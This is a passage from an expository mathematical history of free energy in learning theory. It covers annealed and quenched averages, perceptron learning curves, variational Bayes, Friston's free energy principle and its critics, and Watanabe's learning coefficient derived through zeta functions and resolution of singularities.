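Because p* does not depend on the dataset and D(w) averages to zero at every w, averaging over datasets removes the last term and leaves −⟨log Z⟩ ≤ −log Z*. The proof does not assume a large sample or a regular model, so the ordering also holds for singular models.

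### Why the annealed value is zero at β = 1

Suppose that the model contains the true distribution q. Then p(x|w₀) = q(x), and Z at β = 1 is the evidence divided by the true probability of the data. For a single parameter w and a single observation, the average of the likelihood ratio is

⟨p(X|w)/q(X)⟩ = ∫ q(x) [p(x|w)/q(x)] dx = ∫ p(x|w) dx = 1

provided that q(x) is positive wherever p(x|w) is. The observations are independent, so the ratio for n of them also averages to 1ⁿ = 1. Averaging over the prior changes nothing, because the prior has total weight one. Hence ⟨Z⟩ = 1 and the annealed free energy is exactly zero at every sample size.

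The result holds for every prior and every number of parameters. The normal-mean model and the two-weight model both have an annealed free energy of 0, although their population free energies at n = 100 are 2.31 and 1.41. Since the learning coefficient appears in the growth of the free energy with n, no annealed calculation of this kind can recover it.

The loss occurs because the annealed average lets the data vary together with the parameters. At β = 1, their joint probability is q(data) × φ(w) × p(data|w)/q(data). The true distribution q cancels, leaving φ(w)p(data|w), the probability of drawing a parameter from the prior and then drawing data from the model with that parameter. *Annealed averages in spin and matrix models* describes the same effect in physical systems, where disorder and state adapt to each other until the disorder contains a "planted" solution, as in an inference problem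 built around a known answer.

Zero is still a correct lower bound on the quenched free energy. This is the familiar fact that a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative.

The gap between the annealed and quenched values also depends on where one sets the zero of energy. If we leave nL_n(w₀) in the exponent, the quenched and population values for the normal-mean model at n = 100 both rise by its average, 141.9, to 143.7 and 144.2. The annealed value becomes 128.5, which is 15.2 below the quenched value instead of 1.8 below it, although the model and the posterior are the same.

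### The normal-mean model at different temperatures

With the true mean at 0, the partition function of the normal-mean model is

Z = (1 + βn)^(−1/2) exp[β²n²x̄²/(2(1 + βn))]

Since x̄² averages 1/n, the quenched value follows directly. For the annealed value, one averages over the data before the parameters, which turns the weight of w into exp(−nβ(1 − β)w²/2). The three formulas are

- annealed: ½ log(1 + nβ(1 − β))
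- quenched: ½ log(1 + βn) − β²n/(2(1 + βn))
- population: ½ log(1 + βn)

At n = 100 they give:

| β | Annealed | Quenched | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 2.31 |
| 2 | −∞ | 1.66 | 2.65 |

The population value exceeds the quenched value by almost exactly β/2, because the population loss contains no noise for the posterior to fit. The gap stays near β/2 as n grows, while both free energies grow like ½ log n, so the population free energy approximates the complexity penalty well in this model.

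The annealed value goes wrong because rare datasets dominate it. At β = 1 and n = 100, Z averages 1, but half of all datasets give a Z below 0.125. The sample mean lies within 0.3 of the true value, zero, in 99.7 percent of datasets, and these contribute only 23 percent of the average Z. The remaining 77 percent comes from the other 0.3 percent of datasets, where some wrong parameter fits much better than the true one.

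Raising β above 1 makes this worse. Z grows with the sample mean x̄ as exp[β²n²x̄²/(2(1 + βn))], while the probability of x̄ falls as exp(−nx̄²/2). Once nβ(β − 1) reaches 1, Z grows at least as fast as the probability falls, so ⟨Z⟩ is infinite. At n = 100 this happens at β = 1.0099, just above the ordinary Bayes value of 1. Z is still finite for every actual dataset, and the quenched value at β = 2 is 1.66.

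At high temperature the differences nearly disappear. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, so that βn is still 100, the annealed, quenched and population values are 2.303, 2.303 and 2.308. The noise in βnL_n(w) is of order β√n, which shrinks as β falls with βn fixed. Physicists call this the high-temperature limit, and in it the population loss is the correct energy.

### Perceptrons that can and cannot learn the rule

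Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, tested the two simpler averages against the quenched theory. They calculated learning curves, mainly for perceptrons, assuming training noisy enough to produce a Gibbs distribution over networks. Their earlier conference paper, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, had covered only realizable rules, which some setting of the student network's weights reproduces perfectly. A rule is realizable, for instance, when the examples come from a "teacher" perceptron of the same kind as the student.

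They used the replica method to compute the quenched average. For a whole number k, Zᵏ is the partition function of k copies of the network trained on the same data, and it is much easier to average than log Z. One averages Zᵏ to get a formula in k, then extends the formula to fractional k and takes the limit k → 0, where (Zᵏ − 1)/k becomes log Z. With a single copy, k = 1, the method gives the annealed answer, as the lecture notes *The quenched free energy and replicas* show.

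The calculations apply to very large networks in which the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) had already used the method on a perceptron that learns a reference perceptron's rule from noisy examples. Haussler and colleagues avoided the method because it interchanges two limits, and nobody had rigorously justified this step.

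Both the annealed and the high-temperature theories predicted the perceptrons' generalization very well for realizable rules, but they generally failed to give the right shape of the learning curve for unrealizable ones. Seung and colleagues found two further signs that the disorder matters when the rule is unrealizable. Raising the temperature can reduce the error on new inputs, and the system can enter a true spin-glass phase, with many equally good minima separated by high barriers.

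The success on realizable rules may seem to contradict the result that the annealed free energy is zero. The difference lies in the energy, which in these models counts wrong answers. If ε(w) is the error rate of a network, one example contributes a factor of 1 with probability 1 − ε(w) and e^(−β) with probability ε(w). Therefore

⟨Z⟩ = ∫ φ(w) [1 − (1 − e^(−β))ε(w)]ⁿ dw

The bracket is below 1 for every network that makes errors, so the integral depends on how much prior mass lies at each error rate ε. At zero temperature the integral becomes the average of (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the expected share of networks that classify all n examples correctly. Haussler and colleagues summed the same quantity over shells of equal error, so their threshold for the Ising perceptron comes from the annealed average, while the lower replica threshold comes from the quenched average.

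An error count can also be read as a log-likelihood, which corresponds to a model in which a fraction 1/(1 + e^β) of the labels are flipped at random. If e^β = 9, the assumed flip rate is 10 percent. With energy measured relative to the teacher's errors, each input on which student and teacher disagree multiplies the student's Boltzmann weight by 1/9 if the label is clean and by 9 if it is flipped. If a tenth of the labels really were flipped, the average factor would be 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1, and the annealed free energy would again be zero. In the realizable models the labels are clean, so the factor is always 1/9. The annealed average is nontrivial there because the Gibbs distribution allows for label noise that the data do not have.

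Clean labels also limit how much an unusual dataset can distort the annealed average. The teacher's weights have zero energy on every dataset and no network can have less, so Z cannot exceed 1. Without a perfect network, this protection is lost. An extreme case is a single network with no adjustable weights and labels set by coin flips. The network's training error is about 50 percent on almost any large dataset, but the annealed average at β = 3 gives 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7 percent, because it favors datasets whose labels happen to agree with the network.

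### A transition at high temperature

The high-temperature theory is simple enough to solve by hand for an Ising perceptron with d weights. Let R be the overlap between student and teacher, which is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if half do. The free energy per weight is

(βn/d) × (1/π) arccos(R) − s(R)

where s(R) is the logarithm of the number of students with overlap R, divided by d. For small βn/d the minimum lies at a low overlap, where there are many students. Setting this minimum equal to the value at R = 1, which is 0, gives βn/d = 1.70. At that point the error of the equilibrium state drops from about 30 percent to zero. The poor state survives as a local minimum up to βn/d = 2.08, so a training procedure could remain stuck there after the perfect state has become favorable.

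Sporre's *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* makes the rule unrealizable by giving the teacher more inputs than the student. For the student, the missing inputs act exactly like Gaussian noise. The arccos(R) above becomes arccos(γR), where γ² is the fraction of the teacher's inputs that the student receives. In the high-temperature theory, the sudden drop gives way to gradual learning once this fraction falls below about 93 percent.

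The replica calculation gives a different boundary. When the student sees 98 percent of the inputs, the high-temperature theory predicts a sudden drop. In the simplest version of the replica theory, Sporre found no such drop at low temperature, and it appeared only as the temperature rose. For large samples, Sporre's high-temperature equation implies that the error approaches its best possible value exponentially fast, whereas the replica theory at a fixed temperature gives an approach of order (log α)/α, with α = n/d. This is an example of the failure that Seung and colleagues reported, and the difference between the two curves is large for someone planning how much data to collect.

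### The same words in 2025 and 2026

Physicists still use the terms as they did in 1992. *SETOL* calls the average of the logarithm "quenched" and the logarithm of the average "annealed". It obtains the population loss only by also expanding the exponential to first order in β. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) likewise treats the annealed average as an approximation that becomes exact at high temperature.

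Research on the internal structure of neural networks uses "annealed" and "quenched" in another way, as in three papers co-written by Daniel Murfet. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how a network's posterior responds to small changes in the data. They define the "annealed posterior" as the distribution proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL(w)), where L is the population loss, and call the ordinary posterior "un-annealed". Wang and Murfet (2026) use the same formula and name in *Patterning*. In the same month, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave the same formula in *Towards Spectroscopy* but called it the "quenched posterior".

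Neither "annealed" nor "quenched" matches the physics of 1992 as a name for the population posterior. Quenched disorder is a dataset held fixed, so the quenched posterior is the ordinary one, built on L_n. The annealed distribution comes from averaging the Boltzmann weight over datasets. In the normal-mean model at n = 100 and β = 1, that average is 1 for every w, so the annealed distribution is the prior, with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution that *Structural Inference* and *Patterning* call annealed has a standard deviation of 0.0995. Balasubramanian used "quenched" for the razor, but the term is easily confused with the average of −log Z. "Population posterior" avoids both problems.

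The choice of word does not affect the measurements, because the experiments sample from a posterior built on the empirical loss near a trained network. They also run at high temperature: Gordon and colleagues set nβ to 3 for their smallest model and 10 for their largest, so with a thousand or more data points β is at most 0.01. If the losses on individual tokens vary by only a few nats across the sampled region, the annealed weight in the 1992 sense is then nearly the same as the population weight, whereas at β = 1 the two are very different.

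## 1993 to 2010: variational free energy and Friston's free energy principle

All three free energies in the previous section require an integral over all the model's parameters, which nobody can compute exactly for a large neural network. For such integrals, physicists often replace the exact distribution with a simpler one, which gives an upper bound on the free energy. In the 1990s machine learning researchers adopted this method and called the bound the variational free energy. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, later applied the same formula to brains, where the unknowns are states of the world instead of model parameters.

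### The variational principle

Let q be any probability distribution over the parameters. Its variational free energy is

F[q] = (average of nL_n under q) + (divergence from q to prior)

To compare this with −log Z, write out the divergence from q to the posterior, φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w))/Z:

∫ q log [qZ / (φ exp(−nL_n))] dw = ∫ q log(q/φ) dw + ∫ q nL_n dw + log Z

The first two terms on the right add up to F[q]. Therefore

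F[q] = −log Z + (divergence from q to posterior)

Because a divergence is never negative, F[q] is at least −log Z, with equality only when q is the posterior. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) calls this the Gibbs variational inequality. At equality, the free energy −log Z splits exactly into energy and entropy.

In the normal-mean model with n = 100 and a sample mean of 0, −log Z is 2.31. If q has the posterior mean but twice the posterior variance, F[q] is 2.46. If q is the prior, the divergence from q to the prior is zero but the average energy is 50, so F[q] is 50.

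The bound is useful because F[q] contains only averages under q, which are easy to compute if q is simple. One chooses a family of simple distributions and minimizes F[q] within it. This yields an approximate posterior and an upper bound on −log Z. The gap between F[q] and −log Z is the divergence from q to the posterior, and calculating it would require the unknown Z. Many papers instead maximize −F[q], which they call the "evidence lower bound", or ELBO.

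### From noisy weights to variational Bayes

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the principle to neural networks in 1993. They gave each weight its own normal distribution, with an adjustable mean and variance, and minimized the expected error plus the description length of the weights, which is the divergence from q to the prior. A weight whose exact value hardly affects the output can stay close to its prior, and then it adds almost nothing to the description length.

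Radford Neal and Hinton used the same bound for hidden variables, in a paper that circulated in 1993 and appeared in 1998. In a mixture model, the hidden variables indicate which component produced each data point. The expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between estimating the hidden variables and refitting the parameters. Neal and Hinton showed that both steps lower the same free energy, so a step that only partly improves the estimates still lowers it.

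Variational Bayes, which Hagai Attias proposed in 1999, puts distributions over both the hidden variables and the parameters. *Improving the Minimum Free Energy Principle to the Maximum Information Efficiency Principle* traces the development of these ideas from Hinton's 1993 work through variational Bayes to Friston.

The usual restriction on q is that some groups of variables must be independent of one another. Kenny (2025) explains in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that one then updates the groups in turn. The new distribution for a group is a Boltzmann distribution whose energy is the total energy averaged over all the other groups. An update never raises the free energy, but the procedure can stop at a local minimum. Watanabe describes this method as equivalent to the mean-field approximation in physics.

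### The gap in singular models

The two-weight model, in which the observations have mean ab, illustrates the effect of assuming that the weights are independent. With standard normal priors and a sample mean of 0, the energy is na²b²/2. If b has variance s, the best distribution for a is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/(1 + ns). The same holds with a and b exchanged, so both weights have the same variance s, which satisfies ns² + s = 1. At n = 100, this variance is 0.095.

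| n | Exact free energy | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 3.15 | 4.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.10 | 6.41 |

The exact posterior is shaped like a cross, with arms along the two lines of best parameters, while q is a round blob where the lines meet. Even so, both free energies grow like ½ log n, where ½ is the model's learning coefficient, and the gap between them grows only like log log n.

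Bhattacharya and colleagues proved a general version of this result when K(w) is a product of powers of the parameters, using the population loss as the energy. For any number of parameters, the best distribution with independent parameters has a free energy of at most λ log n plus a constant. The posterior is not a product of independent distributions at any finite n.

The result depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose that the observations have mean a + b instead, with the same priors and a sample mean of 0. Every pair with a + b = 0 fits equally well, so the model is singular by Watanabe's definition. The exact free energy is ½ log(1 + 2n), and the learning coefficient is again ½. But the posterior is now a narrow ridge diagonal to the axes. If a and b are independent under q, q cannot follow the ridge, so the best q is narrow in both directions. Its free energy is log(1 + n), so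 its coefficient of log n is 1, twice the learning coefficient. If we use a + b and a − b as the parameters, the posterior factorizes and the gap between the two free energies disappears.

A gap of this size can reverse a comparison between models. At n = 100, the sum model has an exact free energy of 2.65 and a variational free energy of 4.62. A rival model has a single parameter for the mean, with a normal prior of standard deviation 5. Its free energy is 3.91 by either method, because one parameter needs no factorization. The evidence favors the sum model by 1.26 nats, or odds of 3.5 to 1, but the variational bound favors the rival by 0.70 nats.

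Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, list the models for which the coefficient of log n in the average variational free energy is known, including linear neural networks, hidden Markov models and normal mixtures. The coefficient is never below λ, and where it is higher, the gap between the variational and Bayesian free energies grows in proportion to log n.

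Wei and Lau also warn that a tighter bound does not guarantee better predictions. Under exact Bayes, λ is the coefficient of both the log n term of the free energy and the 1/n term of the generalization error. Under a variational approximation the two coefficients generally differ, and in linear networks either can be larger.

### Gaussian mixtures

Kazuho Watanabe and Sumio Watanabe worked out the mixture case in *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation* (2006). They fit a mixture of k normal distributions to data from a mixture of only k₀. The data have D dimensions, every component has variance 1, and the means and mixing weights are unknown. Under their q, the labels are independent of the parameters. The prior density of the mixing weights is proportional to their product raised to the power η − 1, so η = 1 gives a flat prior.

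They proved that the variational free energy, with energy measured from the true distribution, is at most a constant plus log n times

- (k − k₀)η + (Dk₀ + k₀ − 1)/2, if η ≤ (D + 1)/2
- (Dk + k − 1)/2, if η is larger

The proof compares two ways of handling the surplus components. The first divides a true component among them, in which case every parameter in the model adds ½ log n to the variational free energy. The second shrinks their mixing weights to about η/n and returns their means to the prior, which adds η log n for each surplus component. The prior on the mixing weights determines which gives the lower free energy.

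For exact Bayes with η = 1, earlier work had shown that the learning coefficient is at most (Dk₀ + k − 1)/2. If the variational upper bound is tight, its coefficient therefore exceeds the learning coefficient by at least (k − k₀)/2. With two true components, five fitted components and η = 1, the formulas give:

| Dimension D | Learning coefficient, at most | Variational coefficient | Half the number of parameters |
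|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 13.5 | 27 |

The difference of 1.5 amounts to about 10 nats at n = 1,000.

The excess arises because the factorized q keeps the weight of a surplus component too small. Under q, the mixing weights have the distribution they would have if the labels were known. If no points belong to a component, its weight must then be of order 1/n. But the labels are hidden, and n observations cannot reveal an extra component with weight below about 1/√n, because K grows as the square of that weight. With a flat prior, the prior mass below 1/√n is √n times the mass below 1/n, which accounts for the extra ½ log n per surplus component.

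Watanabe and Watanabe checked the upper bound on samples of 100 and 1,000 points from two-component mixtures. The measured growth of the variational free energy, averaged over 100 draws, matched the bound's coefficient. They started the algorithm near the true parameters, so the experiment tests the value of the minimum but not whether the algorithm would find it from other starting points. A matching lower bound remained a conjecture. Watanabe and Watanabe (2005), in *Variational Bayesian Stochastic Complexity of Mixture Models*, treated the wider class of mixtures of exponential-family distributions.

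They considered the bound a rather good approximation for choosing models, since the excess does not grow with the dimension of the data. However, at η = 1 each surplus component adds a penalty of log n under the bound and at most ½ log n under the evidence, so ranking by the bound favors smaller mixtures.

### Friston's free energy

In papers from 2005 to 2010, Friston used the variational formula to describe perception and action. The unknowns are hidden states s of the world, such as whether a place is warm, and the data are an organism's current sensations o. The organism has a generative model p(s, o), a joint probability distribution over states and sensations. For a distribution q over the hidden states,

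F(q, o) = average under q of [log q(s) − log p(s, o)] = −log p(o) + (divergence from q to p(s|o))

The term −log p(o) is the surprise of the sensation, and F is an upper bound on it. Perception lowers F by changing q, which brings the organism's beliefs closer to the Bayesian posterior, while action lowers F by changing the sensations.

Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being in a warm place and 0.1 to being in a cold one. Its skin feels cold with probability 0.1 in a warm place and 0.8 in a cold place. The total probability of feeling cold is 0.17, so the surprise of that sensation is 1.77 nats. If the animal feels cold but keeps its prior beliefs, its free energy is 2.09 nats. Updating them to the posterior, which gives the warm place a probability of only 0.53, lowers the free energy to 1.77, the lowest value perception can reach for that sensation. If the animal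 then moves and its skin feels warm, the surprise falls to 0.19.

The 2009 paper, with Stefan Kiebel, connects the principle to predictive coding, in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives the prediction errors from it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes how the theory maps onto cortical circuits, with separate units for predictions and errors. The weight on each error, called its precision, corresponds to the gain of a synapse.

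### Expected free energy

The bound applies only to sensations that have already occurred. To choose among future actions, Friston and colleagues introduced the expected free energy. Levine writes it, for each time step of a policy, as

(average of −log g(o)) − (expected information that o gives about s)

Here g is a goal distribution, which gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. Both terms are averages over observations the agent predicts under the policy. The first penalizes observations the agent does not want, and the second rewards observations that would reduce its uncertainty.

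Expected free energy is not an upper bound on expected surprise. Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails. An agent can look at it or watch an unrelated coin toss, and has no preference between heads and tails. The expected surprise, which is the average of −log g(o), is log 2, or 0.69 nats, for both actions. Looking provides 0.69 nats of information about the hidden coin and watching the other toss provides none, so the expected free energy is 0 for looking, which is below the expected surprise, and 0.69 for watching. With exact perception, the average variational free energy equals the expected surprise, so an agent that minimized it would have no reason to look.

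Kenny reaches the same conclusion algebraically. The usual derivation of expected free energy from variational free energy assumes at one step that an observation does not change beliefs about the hidden state. Taken literally, this assumption would make the information term zero.

Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, restore a connection between the two by adding "epistemic priors", which favor informative actions, to the generative model. Minimizing the variational free energy of this enlarged model then gives the expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term. The result supports the claim that planning and perception can share one method. However, the enlarged model's free energy does not bound the surprise of sensations under the original model.

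The information term is also used to answer the well-known objection that organisms that minimize surprise should seek out a dark, quiet room and stay there. Levine gives the standard answer, that the goal distribution makes such a room undesirable and the information term makes it unrewarding.

### Objections to the principle and the replies

Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, argues that researchers can adjust theories of this kind afterward to fit almost any result. Mangalam also argues that "free energy" is used as a mathematical, a metaphorical and a metaphysical term. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports a related complaint, that the free energy principle's predictions differ too little from those of other theories to count as falsifiable. It also gives Friston's answer that the principle is a mathematical construct, so falsifiability is not a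 clear goal for it.

Defenders compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, as in *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*. The comparison is fair, but it supports much of the objection. Physicists can't use least action to predict a pendulum's motion until they specify the pendulum's energies. Likewise, an experiment can test a particular generative model of a brain, but a failure would count against that model and not against the principle.

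Researchers also dispute whether a system that minimizes free energy is actually making inferences. When q is the exact posterior, F equals −log p(o) by algebra alone. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) therefore notes that the two can be equal without any physical system performing Bayesian inference.

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston writes that the brain looks "as if" it makes sense of its inputs under a generative model, and that this description is exact at a suitable scale. He compares it to the way astronomers can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating the moon as a sphere. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff answers in *Response to Karl Friston* that such a description is exact only in an idealized model, like Galileo's ball rolling without friction. Kirchhoff concludes that exact mathematics is not evidence of a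 mechanism in real brains, though he does not think this discredits the principle.

The principle also relies on the Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that the literature confuses this statistical tool with a physical boundary between organism and environment. They propose calling the tool a "Pearl blanket" and the boundary a "Friston blanket". Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, disputes their claim that philosophical arguments from the principle depend essentially on the blanket.

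### Free energy in joules

Kenny writes that Friston's early papers frequently conflate variational free energy with thermodynamic free energy, the energy available to do physical work. The two have the same algebraic form. If a physical system at temperature T has a distribution q over its microstates, its free energy exceeds the equilibrium value by k_BT times the divergence from q to the Boltzmann distribution, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The system releases this excess as heat if it relaxes to equilibrium without doing work. At body temperature, one nat of divergence corresponds to about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

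But the conversion works only if the reference distribution is the equilibrium distribution of physical microstates. In the cold animal example, perception lowered the free energy by 0.32 nats. We cannot convert this to joules, because the generative model describes warm and cold places, not the molecules of the brain. Kenny sketches a model of the brain in which the two free energies would coincide, but calls the idea speculative.

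| | Bayes free energy | Variational free energy of a statistical model | Friston's free energy | Thermodynamic free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | The dataset | The dataset | Sensations and hidden states of the world | The microstate |
| What is integrated out | Parameters, and any hidden variables | The same, averaged under q | Hidden states, averaged under q | Microstates |
| What is minimized | Nothing for a single model; −log Z when comparing models | F[q], over the allowed distributions q | F(q, o), over q in perception and over o through action | The free energy, as the system relaxes at fixed temperature and volume |
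| Dataset of size n? | Yes | Yes | No, only current or recent sensations | No |
| Law for large n? | Yes, with λ log n | In the solved cases, with a coefficient of at least λ | No | No |
| Unit | Nats | Nats | Nats | Joules |

Friston's framework also covers slow learning, in which an organism adjusts the parameters of its generative model over many observations. Kenny's formula for this case adds the divergence from q to the prior over those parameters. Because this learning has a sample size, the asymptotic results for variational Bayes are relevant to it, but not to the perception of a single scene.

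## 1998 to 2009: the density of states and the learning coefficient

MacKay's and Balasubramanian's formulas both fail for the two-weight model, because the loss does not resemble a quadratic bowl where the two lines of best parameters cross. In a series of papers that began in 1998, Sumio Watanabe, then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed a method that does not require the loss to have this shape. He first calculated how much prior mass lies at each level of loss, then used that to calculate the free energy. Physicists do much the same when they start from a material's density of states, the number of states per unit of energy.

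### Prior mass near the minimum

Let V(ε) be the prior mass of the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum:

V(ε) = ∫ φ(w) dw, over all w with K(w) ≤ ε

The density of states v(ε) is the derivative of V(ε). Watanabe called it the "state density function" in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*.

Two loss functions, each with parameters a and b, show how much V can vary. In both cases the prior is uniform on the square [−1, 1]².

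For K = a² + b², the condition K ≤ ε describes a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε and the square has area 4, so V(ε) = πε/4. At ε = 0.0001 this is 0.000079.

For K = a²b², the condition is |ab| ≤ √ε. If |a| is below √ε, every value of b satisfies it, which contributes √ε to the prior mass. If |a| is larger, |b| must be below √ε/|a|, and integrating this over |a| from √ε to 1 contributes √ε log(1/√ε). The total is

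V(ε) = √ε [1 + ½ log(1/ε)]

At ε = 0.0001 this is 0.056, about 700 times as much as in the first case.

| ε | V for a² + b² | V for a²b² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000079 | 0.056 | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000079 | 0.0079 | 10,068 |

Watanabe proved that the same kind of law holds for any analytic K, meaning one that equals a convergent power series around every point. As ε goes to zero,

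V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is the multiplicity and c is a positive constant. For a² + b², λ = 1 and m = 1. For a²b², λ = ½ and m = 2. In a regular model with d parameters, the near-optimal region is an ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε in every direction, so its volume shrinks as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, recall that λ is equivalently the limit of log V(ε)/log ε. This ratio can converge slowly. For a²b² it is only 0.31 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.37 at ε = 0.00000001, because the logarithmic factor is still growing.

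*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that two losses can vanish on the same set of parameters and still have different learning coefficients λ. An example is a pair of normal models with variance 1, one with mean w and the other with mean w³. If the true mean is 0, their losses are w²/2 and w⁶/2, which both vanish only at w = 0. With a uniform prior from −1 to 1, V(ε) is (2ε)^(1/2) for the first and (2ε)^(1/6) for the second, so λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/6 for the second.

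### The zeta function

Few models allow such a direct calculation of V. Watanabe found λ and m from another function, the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ t^z v(t) dt

When z is negative, K^z becomes infinite at the best parameters. Whether the integral still converges depends on how much prior mass lies near them. If v(t) is proportional to t^(λ−1), the integral from 0 to 1 is proportional to 1/(z + λ), which has a pole at z = −λ. A factor of log(1/t) in v(t) turns this into 1/(z + λ)². The largest pole of ζ is therefore −λ, and its order is m.

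For a²b² the integral splits into two equal factors and gives ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², with a double pole at −½. For a² + b² it gives (π/4)/(z + 1) plus a part with no poles, so ζ has a single pole at −1. Both results agree with the volume calculation.

*Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999) uses Mikio Sato's b-function to extend ζ beyond the values of z where the integral converges. For every analytic K there is a differential operator that turns K^(z+1) into b(z)K^z, where b is a polynomial. If K = w², for example, differentiating w^(2z+2) twice gives (2z + 2)(2z + 1)w^(2z). Integration by parts then expresses ζ(z) as 1/b(z) times an integral containing K^(z+1), which converges for lower values of z. Poles can come only from the zeros of b and their shifts by whole numbers. Those zeros are negative rational numbers, so λ is always a positive rational number.

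### Resolution of singularities

The b-function shows that λ exists but is seldom a practical way to calculate it. For that, Watanabe used a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates w = g(u) that turns K into a product of powers, however complicated the set of best parameters is. In each patch of the new coordinates,

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

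φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ ⋯ u_d^h_d|

The exponents are whole numbers, |g′(u)| measures how much the change of coordinates stretches or compresses volume, and b(u) is a positive function (unrelated to Sato's polynomial). Mathematicians call this form normal crossing.

The zeta function now separates into one integral for each coordinate. The integral of u^(2kz+h) from 0 to 1 is 1/(2kz + h + 1), which has a pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). Taking the largest pole gives

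λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches

and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that attain this minimum. Coordinates with k_j = 0 do not count.

The loss a²b² is already a product, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates. Each coordinate gives ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. Elsewhere on the two lines only one factor vanishes, which gives λ = ½ and m = 1, so the crossing point adds the logarithm without changing the exponent.

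The substitution a = u, b = uv turns the loss a² + b² from a sum into the product u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it has no effect on λ. The factor u² gives k = 1, and the substitution multiplies volume by |u|, which gives h = 1. Therefore λ = 1 and m = 1. The same substitution with a and b exchanged covers the rest of the plane. This kind of substitution, called a blow-up, replaces the origin with the set of all directions through it.

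Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a small neural network with

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

In one of the decisive patches, c = ab(bv − 1). Then ab + c = ab²v, so K = a²b⁴(1 + v²), and the compression factor is |a|b². The coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the coordinate b gives (2 + 1)/4 = ¾. No other patch gives a smaller value, so λ = ¾ and m = 1. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

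Two rules in Watanabe's 2024 review provide a check. When K is a sum of functions of separate parameters, λ is the sum of their coefficients, and when K is a product of such functions, λ is the smallest of their coefficients. Writing c′ for ab + c turns the loss into c′² + a²b⁴. The first term has coefficient ½ and the second has coefficient ¼, the smaller of ½ and ¼, so λ is ¾.

Even a partial change of coordinates gives an upper bound on λ. Watanabe used this for networks with one hidden layer, M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, when a network with only H₀ hidden units generated the data:

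λ ≤ ½ [H₀(M + N + 1) + (H − H₀) × min(M + 1, N)]

For a network with 10 inputs, one output and 20 hidden units, and a true function that needs 5 of them, the upper bound on λ is 37.5. The network has 240 parameters, and a regular model with that many parameters would have λ = 120. The bound is much lower because each surplus unit has 12 parameters but adds at most ½ to λ. The bound need not be tight. For a network with output a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) and a true output of zero, the bound is 1, but Watanabe obtained λ = 2/3 in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*.

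Different resolutions of the same model give the same λ and m. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates a local version of this fact, that analytic changes of coordinates leave the learning coefficient at an interior point unchanged. The coefficient of the variational free energy can change under such coordinate changes, as it did in the model with mean a + b.

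Calculating λ exactly is still difficult for all but very small models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds λ at the origin for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps grows at most quadratically with the polynomial's degree, but the algorithm does not extend to models with three or more parameters.

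### From the density of states to the free energy

The population posterior at β = 1 weights each parameter by exp(−nK(w)), which depends on w only through K. Its partition function is therefore an integral over levels of loss:

Z* = ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt

This is the Laplace transform of the density of states. To evaluate it for large n, substitute t = s/n. The factor t^(λ−1) dt becomes n^(−λ) s^(λ−1) ds, and log(1/t) becomes log n − log s, in which log n dominates. The remaining integral over s is a gamma function, Γ, and the result is

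−log Z* = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log[cΓ(λ + 1)] + terms that vanish as n grows

For the two losses on the square, one can also evaluate Z* numerically and compare:

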